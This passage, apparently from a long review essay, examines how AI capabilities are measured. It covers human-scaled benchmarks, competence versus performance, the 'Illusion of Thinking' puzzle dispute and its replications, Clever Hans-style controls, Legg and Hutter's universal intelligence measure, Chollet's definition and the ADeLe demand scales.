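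Epoch AI lets a model delegate parts of its work to subagents, as long as the total stays within the budget. This seems fairer to parallel systems than banning subagents. The $300 limit roughly corresponds to work, the total amount of computation, and the 72-hour limit to depth, the number of steps that can happen one after another. A model can spend the money on one long line of reasoning or on many short ones.

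The budget is still arbitrary, and a model that fails with $300 might succeed with $3,000. Testers could publish scores at several budgets and time limits, which would show whether a system needs more total work, more time, or an approach it doesn't have.

### When a human scale is the right one

People who use AI at work mostly want to know which human work it can do, and a human scale suits that purpose. A manager deciding whether to give a model a two-hour programming job can make some use of a time horizon measured in hours, but can interpret an Epoch index of 150 only by comparing it with other models' scores. A government worried about cyberattacks may want to know how much skilled labour a model could replace. For these purposes, a test can ignore abilities that have no use in human work.

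This is a good defence of the choice of scale if the test resembles the work. But METR's tasks are tidier than most real projects, and Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on messier tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google that METR's graph greatly overstates what models can do in real research. If he is right, the measure makes AI look too capable, which is the opposite of the error the argument predicts.

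A human scale is much less useful for finding abilities that people lack. A model's time horizon in hours could stay the same while the model learned to find patterns across millions of records, because no person's working day includes that task. Safety testers who want to know what a thousand cooperating copies could do also need to test the copies together, because the hours one person would take to do a task don't measure what many copies can do at once.

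A human scale is poorly suited to comparing systems that have both passed the human level, because ARC-AGI-3's maximum score and the limit of 10% per domain remove much of the difference between them. It is also little help for comparing an octopus with a language model, since neither was meant to do a person's job.

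## Telling a missing ability from an unfamiliar one

A test score alone isn't enough to determine what a model can do, because the model can lose points over a misplaced bracket even when it has the ability being tested, or gain points without that ability if the questions leaked.

Linguists and psychologists handle this by separating competence from performance, a distinction that goes back to Noam Chomsky. The philosophers Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, define performance as how well a system's behaviour meets the standard for success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats performs well without competence, and a competent student who panics in the exam performs badly.

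### Underrating and overrating a machine

Millière and Rathkopf describe two ways of underrating a language model. The first, which they call auxiliary oversight, is to assume that a failure always shows a missing ability. The failure may instead come from an auxiliary demand, which is something a test requires that isn't part of the ability it is meant to measure. The psychologist Jean Piaget, for example, noticed that babies under about nine months don't look for a toy hidden under a cloth, and concluded that they don't know it still exists. Many later researchers think the babies do know, but forget about the toy or can't coordinate the movements needed to reach it.

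The second error is mechanistic chauvinism, dismissing a successful method because it isn't the human one. A network is competent at addition if it has learned a general method, even one that no person uses. Looking up every sum in a memorised table doesn't count, because the network can't handle a sum that isn't in the table. The two parallel paths Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add 36 and 59 may be such a general method, if they work for sums in general.

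One could object that the human case is the natural standard, because human thought is the only undisputed example of thought that uses language, and models learn from human text. Millière and Rathkopf accept the human case as a place to start looking. They reject only making human methods part of the definition of an ability, because then no machine could have the ability no matter what it did, and experiments would be pointless.

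An unfamiliar method is still a good reason to test further. If a person can add 36 and 59, we can predict roughly how they will do on other sums, because we know a lot about people. We know much less about where an unfamiliar method will fail. Asking for more evidence isn't chauvinism, though it would be chauvinism to conclude from the method alone that the ability is missing.

People also make the opposite error of reading human abilities into a machine's success. Melanie Mitchell, in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, compares photographs of a baby, a monkey and a robot that all seem to be smiling. The baby is probably happy, but in monkeys this expression signals terror, and the robot is only running a program. A machine's fluent text can likewise resemble a person's without coming from the same abilities.

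Millière and Rathkopf think AI researchers guard against this error much more than against the other two. Researchers readily suspect that a model got the right answer for the wrong reason, but they seldom suspect that it got the wrong answer for a reason unrelated to the ability being tested. Some scholars in linguistics have used the distinction between competence and performance to dismiss language models altogether, arguing that the models capture only how people use language and not the underlying knowledge. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, considers this dismissal premature.

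### Grammar, nested sentences and scrambled alphabets

Millière and Rathkopf describe a clear example from Hu and Frank, who tested language models' sensitivity to grammar in two ways. The first was to show a model "every child has studied" and "every child have studied", labelled 1 and 2, and ask which sentence was better. The second was to check whether the model assigned a higher probability to the grammatical sentence. The models often did better on the second test. According to Mitchell, several fairly small models showed competence on that test but did poorly when asked to choose.

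Besides sensitivity to grammar, answering the question requires understanding the instruction to compare two sentences and reply with a number. Hu and Frank therefore treat the explicit judgement as an auxiliary demand. This demand meets both of Millière and Rathkopf's conditions, because it lowers the score and is conceptually separate from the ability being tested. But proofreading requires explicit judgements, so the lower score is the relevant one for that use.

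Comparing models with people is unfair when the two are tested under different conditions. Lakretz and colleagues tested both on sentences with clauses nested inside each other, such as "The nurse that the farmers that the clerk knows like is late", in which each verb has to agree with its own noun, sometimes several words away. People did better than the models. But Lampinen pointed out that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had no preparation. When he put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences nested more deeply than any the people had seen.

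Examples might teach a model something instead of revealing what it already knows. But a few sentences could hardly teach it English grammar from nothing, and the same objection applies to the training the people received. At the least, the original comparison didn't show that the models lacked the ability.

A third dispute, over whether GPT models can reason by analogy, is harder to settle. In 2023 Webb and colleagues reported that GPT-3 matched or beat people on several tests of analogy. One test used strings of letters. If abc changes to abd, then pqrs should change to pqrt, because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell then gave GPT models and people similar problems with a scrambled alphabet. If the alphabet begins x, k, f, q, b, and xkf changes to xkq, then kfq should change to kfb. They also tried alphabets made of symbols such as % and &. People did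 about as well as they had with the normal alphabet, but the models did substantially worse. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to make analogies.

Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which models couldn't do reliably without a tool such as a Python interpreter. On this view, the models may be able to reason through the analogy but fail at the counting. People have to keep track of positions too, but this is easier for them because they can look back at the printed alphabet.

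Counting may be part of the ability being tested here, rather than an auxiliary skill. Someone who can work out "the next letter" only in the familiar alphabet may have memorised the alphabet without grasping the relation. One control is to ask which letter follows q in the new alphabet, with no analogy involved. If a model fails at this, its failure on the analogies is little evidence about its ability to reason by analogy. Counting is a poor explanation for the failure if the model answers the control correctly and still gets the analogies wrong.

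Some obstacles lie outside the question. A model may need more computation than the tester allows, as with the short answers on GSM8K. Millière and Rathkopf discuss an experimental model that can repeat its internal steps before it answers. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and "had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". Its top answer was "jars" after a few steps and the correct "glow sticks" after more. Processes inside a network can also interfere with each other. The small network that learned to add by rotating angles still made mistakes on new sums after it had formed the general method, because answers it had memorised earlier interfered with that method.

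### The "Illusion of Thinking" dispute

The best-known dispute about auxiliary demands began in June 2025, when Shojaee, Mirzadeh and four colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested reasoning models, which are language models trained to write a long chain of thought before answering, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. They gave the models puzzles whose size they could increase step by step without changing the rules.

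One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi. A stack of disks sits on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move *n* disks, the player moves the *n* − 1 smaller disks out of the way, moves the largest, and then moves the smaller ones back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so *n* disks need at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

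The models had to write out every move, and a simulator checked the list. One illegal move meant failure. The table shows how fast the task grows, assuming 10 tokens per move, an estimate from one of the study's critics. The last column gives the chance of a flawless list for a hypothetical model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | Chance of a flawless list |
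|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | practically 0% |

Shojaee and colleagues found that ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models on small puzzles but did worse on medium ones. Beyond a certain size (around eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi), both kinds of model failed almost every time. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the solution method in the prompt didn't noticeably help. The researchers concluded that the models hadn't developed reasoning that generalises beyond a certain level of complexity.

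A few days later, Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, most of which the AI model Claude Opus wrote. Lawsen blamed the experiment's design, which limited the models to 64,000 tokens, too few to list every move for 15 disks. In someone else's replication, a model had stopped partway and written that it was doing so to avoid making the answer too long. Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and they mostly got it right in under 5,000 tokens.

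The reply also identified a clear mistake in the Apple study, in which models lost points for failing to solve impossible puzzles. In the River Crossing puzzle, several actors and their agents must cross a river, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The study included versions with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution.

Shojaee and colleagues revised their paper in response. They dropped the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs, but kept their main conclusion. The collapse at eight disks came far below the token limit, since listing the moves takes only about 2,550 tokens. The first wrong move in these puzzles typically came around move 40 of 255. Lawsen had also acknowledged that the collapse came well before the models ran out of room, and that the test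 with programs had too few trials for firm conclusions.

The program test also doesn't show that a model could have discovered the solution method, only that it can produce it. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, so the models had probably seen the program many times in training.

Small errors adding up over a long list of moves don't fully explain the collapse either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on puzzles with five disks. If it solved 97% of them, its error rate was about 0.1% per move. At that rate, it should still have solved 77% of the puzzles with eight disks, and the chance of a first mistake by move 40 would have been only about 4%. The model therefore seems to have made more errors per move on the larger puzzle. Random choice of tokens wasn't the main cause. When Shojaee and colleagues removed that randomness from DeepSeek-R1, the model still collapsed,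 at eight disks instead of nine.

### Later replications

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, ten times for each setting. In the Tower of Hanoi, the model had to give only a few moves at a time, so it never had to write a long list. It still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, and began to struggle with only four disks. They rarely broke the rules, but often moved disks back and forth without making progress. This is good evidence that output limits weren't the whole problem.

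In River Crossing, by contrast, when all the puzzles were solvable, the model succeeded with as many as 100 pairs and a boat for four. The hardest puzzle had five pairs and a boat for three. With a boat for four, two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back. Repeating this simple routine moves 100 pairs in 197 crossings. A boat for three can't hold two pairs, so the player has to split pairs and plan around the rule. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, as Lawsen had argued. Gemini 2.5 Pro also had little trouble with the small puzzles and a boat for two, while the models in the Apple study had mostly failed from three pairs onwards, so that failure was evidently not common to all reasoning models.

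Other researchers separated making a plan from carrying it out. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) supplied the solution method and asked for each move in a new request that showed only the current position. On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% on every step. Errors like these are easy to correct by asking several times and taking the most common answer. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) used single steps and this kind of voting to complete a task of over a million steps, as many as a 20-disk puzzle requires.

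Voting failed on another of Apple's puzzles, Checkers Jumping, in which two rows of coloured pieces must swap places. Pushkin and Abbé found that GPT-5.2 solved every puzzle with 14 pieces of each colour, none with 15, and 96% with 16. A tester who tried only 15 would have thought that GPT-5.2 couldn't do the puzzle at all. With 15, the model got a few particular steps wrong more than half the time, so more votes only confirmed the mistake. It solved every one of these puzzles when the researchers had it work out the next eight moves at those steps and compared several attempts. Different models got stuck on different steps.

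*Planning with Transformers* (2026) traces failures on the Tower of Hanoi to a similar source. In models trained on the puzzle, most errors came from the arithmetic needed to track positions, and performance improved sharply when a separate module handled it. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that a newer model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, finds nearly optimal plans for rearranging stacks of blocks, another puzzle in the Apple study.

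But models still show this pattern of collapse. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview on nine kinds of puzzle and report that accuracy often fell by more than 50% past a certain size. They argue that a system that genuinely reasons would get worse gradually, so an abrupt fall points to pattern matching. However, all-or-nothing scoring alone can cause an abrupt fall, as the table above shows, just as it can make progress on ten-digit answers look sudden.

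The experiments support a narrower claim than the original one. Reasoning models in 2025 were unreliable at carrying out long, exact sequences of steps without help, even when they had the method and enough room to write. This limitation matters to anyone who needs such work done in one go. The results don't show that the models couldn't reason about the puzzles. They also don't show that the limitation is permanent, since splitting up the work removed many of the failures. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 stayed accurate at large depths on a different kind of sequential problem when they could run code.

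Whether a test should allow code depends on its purpose. Shojaee and colleagues compare allowing code to letting a student use software in an integration exam, where the teacher already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student understands. An employer who needs the integral would let the student use it.

### Right grids and unintended rules

In the Apple study, it was unclear whether the failing models had the ability after all. Mitchell's group found the reverse problem with ConceptARC, a simpler relative of ARC in which each puzzle focuses on one basic concept, such as inside and outside. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The group tested OpenAI's o3, a Claude model, a Gemini model and people, asking each to state the rule as well as produce the grid.

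When the models got the grid right, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. In the other cases, the rule either didn't fit the examples or fitted them but missed the puzzle's concept. The models received the grids as text, with a number for each colour. In one puzzle about horizontal and vertical shapes, Gemini used properties of these numbers, and o3 stated a wrong rule that happened to give the right grid.

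Mitchell concludes that accuracy alone may overestimate the models' capacity for abstract reasoning. This conclusion relies on the models' descriptions of the rules they used, and such descriptions can be false, as when Claude wrongly described how it does addition. But the stated rules nearly always matched the grids that the models produced, including the wrong grids, which makes it more likely that the models used those rules.

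An unintended rule isn't always a shortcut. If the output in every example keeps only the largest shape, and that shape is always light blue, the color with the highest number, then at least three rules fit: keep the largest shape, keep the light blue shape, or keep the shape whose color has the highest number. Two changes to the puzzle can distinguish these rules.

| Rule | Original puzzle | Colours get new numbers | Two smaller shapes of one colour cover more squares together |
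|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the largest shape | Right | Right | Right |
| Keep the colour that covers the most squares | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Keep the colour with the highest number | Right | Wrong | Right |

The rule about numbers looks like a shortcut, because the answer shouldn't depend on arbitrary numbering. The rule about the most common colour, however, uses the picture itself, and nothing in the examples rules it out. People prefer the rule about shapes because they tend to see objects first, as the puzzle's designer expected. A system that chose the colour rule has failed to guess what a person had in mind, which matters if it has to work with people, but it has still found a pattern and applied it.

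Even the rule about numbers results partly from how the test was presented. The models saw only numbers, while people saw colours and couldn't have used the numbers. Giving both the same pictures would be fairer, but it creates an auxiliary demand for the models, which did badly when they had to work from images. In some of these cases they stated the intended rule but failed to carry it out because they misjudged, for example, how many rows and columns the grid had. Judging a model by accuracy alone can therefore overrate it on the text version and underrate it on the image version.

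### Clever Hans and how to check an ability

The same kind of investigation settled the case of Clever Hans, a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic, read clocks and recognise playing cards. He answered by tapping a hoof. Many people suspected his trainer of fraud, but Hans could answer even when the trainer was away. An official study in 1904 declared his abilities genuine.

In 1907, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst used a series of controls to find out how the horse Hans seemed to do arithmetic. Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer, and also when he couldn't see the questioner's face. He had been watching for slight, involuntary changes of expression that showed him when to stop tapping, and he could still read them when Pfungst tried to suppress his own. Hans couldn't do arithmetic, but he was extraordinarily good at reading human faces, which no one had thought to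 test.

Pfungst's approach suggests three checks that work for animals and machines:

1. Vary the items in ways that shouldn't matter to the ability. Lewis and Mitchell did this when they scrambled the alphabet.
2. If the system succeeded, remove the cue it may be relying on. If it failed, remove the demand that may be getting in its way. Pfungst hid the questioner's face, and Lampinen gave the models some of the preparation that people had received.
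3. Look at the mechanism, directly if possible, or through patterns of errors, response times and stated rules.

Mitchell recommends that researchers watch for their own tendency to see human traits in machines, design controls for rival explanations, vary the test items, ask about mechanisms, separate performance from competence, study failures, and publish negative results. As an example of learning from failures, she cites a study in which GPT-4 made more errors when the correct answer was unlikely text, even when the task was otherwise equivalent. This suggests that its training to predict text affected its answers.

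The checks are most convincing when researchers predict the result. If the models failed at scrambled alphabets only because of counting, help with counting should fix their answers, and other help of similar length should not. Without a prediction like this, someone defending the model can blame each new failure on another demand. No failure proves that an ability is missing, but a missing ability becomes a better explanation each time someone removes a plausible obstacle and the system still fails.

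### Cases the checks leave undecided

Controls can introduce new problems. In 2007 researchers reported that babies preferred a puppet that helped another puppet climb a hill over one that pushed it down. A second group noticed that the climbing puppet bounced at the top only in the helping scenes. When they varied the bouncing, the babies' choices depended on the bouncing rather than the helping. One of the original researchers replied in 2015 that the second group's scenes might have made it harder for babies to see what the climber was trying to do. In 2024 a much larger study across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. This work on one simple experiment took 17 years, and developers usually replace an AI model long before anyone could study it as thoroughly.

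Help can also supply the ability that the test was meant to measure. The system that completed a million steps had software that split the task into single moves and counted the votes. The model produced the moves, but it didn't have to organise the task or detect its own mistakes. Whether the ability belongs to the model or to the whole system depends on how ability is defined. Competence "under ideal conditions" also depends on a definition, since nobody has fixed how much time, memory or guidance counts as ideal.

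Looking inside a model doesn't always show whether it lacks an ability or has an unfamiliar form of it. Millière and Rathkopf warn that researchers can find a recognisable pattern in a large network that contributes little to its behaviour, and may be tempted to see human-like reasoning in it. They also cite evidence that a trained network can use several methods for the same task at once, some more general than others. A network might get most sums right with a general method but others wrong because a cruder method interferes. There would then be no simple answer to whether it can add, though researchers could still say which sums it gets right and why.

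## Measures that try not to depend on the human case

Pfungst had to think of facial cues before he could test whether the horse Clever Hans was reading them. A measure that relied less on human guesses about what to look for might detect abilities that nobody has named.

### Legg and Hutter's universal measure

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a measure that would work for people, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots. They defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned this definition into a formula. They rejected IQ scores, which compare a person with a group of other people, because the performance of machines varies too much and changes too fast for any group to serve as the standard.

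In their set-up, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent replies with an action. The agent doesn't have to understand instructions, because the rewards guide it towards the goal, as food does in animal experiments. The agent's score is

Υ(π) = sum over all environments μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V(π, μ) is the total reward, at most 1, that the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment on a chosen computer, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight. The sum covers every environment that a computer program can describe.

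The weights follow Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people would continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits the first four numbers, but it gives 58 next. Legg and Hutter want the measure to reward agents that expect 10, so it gives simple environments more weight.

Two slightly simplified environments from their paper show how the sum works. In the first, the agent has two buttons and earns 2^(−*k*) in round *k* if it presses a different button from last time. An agent that always alternates earns 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1/2, and one that presses at random earns half of that on average. In the second, the agent is at the bottom of a playground slide. Resting there earns 2^(−*k*−4). Climbing earns nothing, but the agent slides down in the next round and earns 2^(−*k*). An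 agent that always rests earns 1/16 in total, and one that climbs whenever it can earns 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 1/3.

Suppose agent A remembers its last move but considers only the next reward, so it alternates the buttons perfectly but never climbs the slide. Agent B plans ahead but forgets its last move, so it climbs the slide whenever it can but presses the buttons at random. The table gives each agent's score using invented lengths for the shortest programs, first with 3 bits for the buttons and 5 bits for the slide, then with the lengths swapped.

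| Agent | Reward from buttons | Reward from slide | Score (buttons 3 bits, slide 5) | Score (buttons 5 bits, slide 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.064 | 0.023 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.042 | 0.049 |

Specialised systems do badly on the full measure. The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because chess is only one environment, and a fairly complex one. A simple program that mostly repeats whatever has brought the most reward so far scores higher than Deep Blue. Legg and Hutter suspect that people might not score much better than some learning algorithms, since much of the human brain is specialised for information from the human senses.

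The formula doesn't depend on how an agent works, so it doesn't favour step-by-step methods over parallel ones. But the environment waits for each reply, so the formula doesn't reward speed, which is one of the main advantages of working in parallel.

### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. If one machine has a short built-in instruction for slides and another has one for alternating buttons, agents A and B can rank in opposite orders on the two machines. Legg and Hutter admitted that rankings can change this way, but expected little difference between simple reference machines when the agents are highly intelligent.

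Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how much the choice of reference machine can change an agent's score. In one environment, an agent whose first action is to do nothing gets the full reward, and any other agent gets nothing for ever. Some reference machines give this environment 99.9% of the total weight, so an agent that never does anything scores above 0.999. Making every ordinary program about ten bits longer is enough to produce such a machine, since 2^(−10) is roughly a thousandth. More generally, any agent that a computer can run gets almost the highest possible score under some reference machine.

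Comparing agents by dominance doesn't avoid the problem. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates any other if the comparison includes every environment a program can describe. For any two agents that behave differently, each has some environment where, once their actions first differ, it receives rewards forever and the other receives nothing.

These machines and environments could be called contrived, and Leike and Hutter agree that the machines are unnatural. But it is hard to define a natural one. They describe an attempt to identify natural machines by how easily machines can simulate one another. It failed because the calculation has no stable answer. Testers could require a machine to be close to a standard machine, but they would still have to choose the standard.

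Even with a sensible machine, the weights are far from neutral. An environment whose shortest program is 50 bits longer than another's counts for about a quadrillionth as much. A program describing a world with faces, language and weather must be very long, so almost everything that people and animals do well would hardly affect their scores. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to connect intelligence with good decisions across many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a justification for the weights.

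### A simple learning program and 20 people

No program can calculate K exactly, so a real test has to approximate the measure. Legg and Veness acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that this isn't straightforward. In *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011), Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues gave a simplified test of this kind to 20 people from a university department and to Q-learning, a standard program that learns how much reward to expect from each action in each situation.

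The test used seven small worlds with three to nine cells. Two figures, Good and Evil, moved through the cells in repeating patterns and left positive or negative rewards behind them. The player had to work out which was which and collect the positive rewards, with 350 moves in total. People saw coloured squares and neutral symbols, because a symbol such as a skull for Evil would have given them an advantage.

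On a scale where random moves score 0 and the maximum is 1, Q-learning averaged 0.259 and the people averaged 0.237, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Both did worse when Good and Evil moved in more complex patterns. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues had tried 400 combinations of settings for Q-learning and used the best, which gave it an advantage. Still, if the test measured general intelligence well, one would expect people to beat such a simple program easily.

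Insa-Cabrera and colleagues didn't consider Q-learning very intelligent, so they concluded that the test probably wasn't general enough. They suspected that it gave too much weight to simple patterns and didn't allow rich interaction. They wanted later tests to include more environments that react to the player, require social skills or let players build on what they have learned.

These changes seem reasonable, but they make the measure depend on the human case again. The researchers judged the test partly by whether it placed people above Q-learning, and their proposals favour things that people do well. Someone who trusted the universal measure could instead accept the result and conclude that people aren't especially good at learning patterns in a world where their knowledge doesn't help.

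### Chollet's case for a human scope

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), by ARC-AGI's creator Chollet, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills within a stated scope of tasks, rather than across all possible tasks. The definition accounts for what the system knows at the start (its priors), its experience, and how hard it is to generalise from that experience to the tasks.

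Chollet separates intelligence from skill because enough prior knowledge or practice can produce skill without much intelligence. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge of card games and practice a new one until each wins 90% of its games. The first needs 50 games and the second five million. They end up equally skilled, but the first is more intelligent by Chollet's definition because it needed less practice. If someone had given the first program a table of winning moves, its quick success would not be evidence of intelligence.

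Chollet argues that because efficiency depends on the scope of tasks, any measure of intelligence does too. He concludes that testers should compare general AI with human intelligence, using tests that assume roughly the knowledge people start with.

The first part of the argument is strong, and Leike and Hutter's results support it. For any agent with a fixed first move, there is an environment in which that move permanently lowers the agent's rewards. No system can learn well in every environment, so a measure has to favour some environments over others.

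But it doesn't follow that the scope should be human. Legg and Hutter mention that rats learn some relationships much more easily by smell than through other senses. Under Chollet's definition, a rat might well count as more intelligent than a person if the scope were telling smells apart. Chollet has a good practical reason for choosing a human scope, since people who ask whether AI is generally intelligent mostly want to know whether it can learn what they can. Stating the scope also tells readers what a score covers. But a test with a human scope can't reveal abilities outside it, so Chollet accepts this part of the argument about tests.

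The definition is also hard to apply to language models, because nobody can list everything a model has already learned from its training text. The definition may be too narrow as well. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all of intelligence. An elderly doctor, for example, may be slow to learn new skills and still reason brilliantly about a difficult case.

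### How ADeLe rates tasks and models

Researchers can also measure what each task requires and compare this with what each model can do. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues developed a system to do this, called ADeLe (annotated demand levels), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). *Nature* published the work in 2026.

They began with 18 rubrics, each explaining how to rate one demand from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as attention, logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The last two cover atypicality (how unlikely it is that the question has appeared elsewhere) and volume (how much there is to do). They also rated how hard the answer is to guess.

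For example, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. Predicting that Sally will look in the basket requires understanding that she falsely believes the marble is still there. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this task might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

The language model GPT-4o then used the rubrics to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, producing 289,944 ratings. Five people rated a sample of them and agreed on a level for each question. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.86 on average.

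Next, Zhou and colleagues gave the questions to 15 language models. To measure a model's knowledge of natural science, they used only questions on which no other demand was higher than the one for natural science. They plotted the model's success rate at each level, fitted an S-shaped curve and found the level at which the model would succeed half the time. For Llama-3.1-405B, that level was 4.3. The 18 numbers found this way make up a model's ability profile.

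Unlike an average score, an ability level doesn't depend much on how many hard questions the test includes. Llama got 62% of the natural-science questions right. If testers added 500 copies of every level-5 question, its average would fall below 40%, but its ability level would still be 4.3. The level also doesn't depend on which other models took the test. Factor analysis can't detect an ability that all the models have to the same degree, but ADeLe can measure it if there is a rubric for it.

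The ratings also revealed gaps in the benchmarks. Most required neither spatial reasoning nor an understanding of other minds. A civil service exam meant to measure logical reasoning also made considerable demands on most of the other abilities. According to *ADeLe*, Microsoft's article about the project, a model can score above 90% on one reasoning test and below 15% on another because the second is more demanding.

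### How well the ratings predict success

If a model's ability is 2 on some scale and a task requires 4, the model will probably fail. For more precise predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate program for each model that uses a question's ratings to estimate the model's chance of success.

They measured how often such a program gives a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction would score 1. The average was 0.84 for new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 for tasks left out of the training and 0.75 for whole benchmarks left out. A language model trained to predict success from the text of the questions did equally well on familiar tasks, slightly worse on new tasks, at 0.79, and much worse on new benchmarks. Training it took 300 hours for each model on a specialised processor, compared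 with four seconds on an ordinary processor for the program that used the ratings.

Microsoft describes the predictions as about 88% accurate on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. In the 2025 preprint, however, 0.88 is GPT-4o's result on familiar tasks by the measure above, which can be very different from the share of correct predictions. For example, OpenAI's o1 answered 84% of the questions correctly, so someone who always predicted success would be right 84% of the time without being able to tell easy questions from hard ones.

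### Whether ADeLe could register an unnamed ability

ADeLe's list of abilities comes from research on human intelligence, animal cognition and AI. Zhou and colleagues left out two abilities from the human list, working memory and processing speed, because they considered them uninformative about machines. But in the supplement to the *Nature* version, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that every such list reflects a culture, and that theirs does so partly because they want people to understand the scales. That aim makes it harder to include an ability that people have no concept of.

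The volume scale might detect some non-human strengths. Ten easy additions have a higher volume than one but need no more quantitative reasoning, so a system that handles enormous quantities of simple work would stand out on volume. But the scale is based on how long a competent person would need, so it doesn't distinguish work that can be split up from work whose steps depend on each other.

The ratings may also assume a particular method of solving a question. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), which builds on ADeLe, describes a question's demands as what a fully competent solver needs to answer it correctly. But different solvers may need different things. ADeLe's first version covers only text, but if it included Hollard and Delius's rotated shapes, a rater might give larger rotations a higher level for spatial reasoning because people find them harder. These levels would mean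 little for the pigeons, which took about the same time at every angle.

An ability without a rubric could still show up in ADeLe's prediction errors. Suppose ADeLe predicts from a model's profile that it will correctly answer about 30 of 100 questions that all involve some kind of hidden pattern, and the model answers 80. Luck couldn't plausibly explain the difference. Researchers could check for leaked questions, look for what the 100 have in common and write a new rubric. But ADeLe's questions come from existing benchmarks, so this approach would miss any ability that those questions don't draw on.

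Good predictions don't prove that the list of scales is complete. Zhou and colleagues found that six of the scales predicted about as well as the full set, which suggests that a list can leave out a lot and still predict well on these benchmarks. The predictions were worse on new benchmarks. Missing abilities might explain this, but Zhou and colleagues think it more likely that the data contained too few combinations of demands and too few very hard questions.

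### Tests made for AI

In "Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests" (2025), Sühr and colleagues call for tests designed for AI. They argue that psychologists calibrate their tests on a particular human population, so nobody knows what these tests measure in a machine until someone checks. They consider it a basic error to treat a model's score as evidence of a human-like trait.

In *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012) rejected both IQ tests and specific tasks, such as chess and the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, as measures of machine intelligence. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues cite a 2003 study that found a relatively simple program could do well on IQ tests.

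Sühr and colleagues are right that a test needs fresh evidence before anyone uses it on a new kind of test-taker. But that is a reason to check human tests on machines and drop the ones that fail, rather than reject them all. Many of ADeLe's scales come from human psychology, and its predictions are evidence that those scales are informative about language models. A test written from scratch for AI would need the same kind of evidence, and it would be no better at finding unfamiliar abilities if its designers thought only of familiar ones.

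*On the Measure of a Model* (2025) recommends that testers measure generality instead of intelligence, and defines generality as the breadth and consistency of performance across tasks. It argues that the concept of intelligence is too unstable, and that users mainly need to know how reliably a system works when tasks change.

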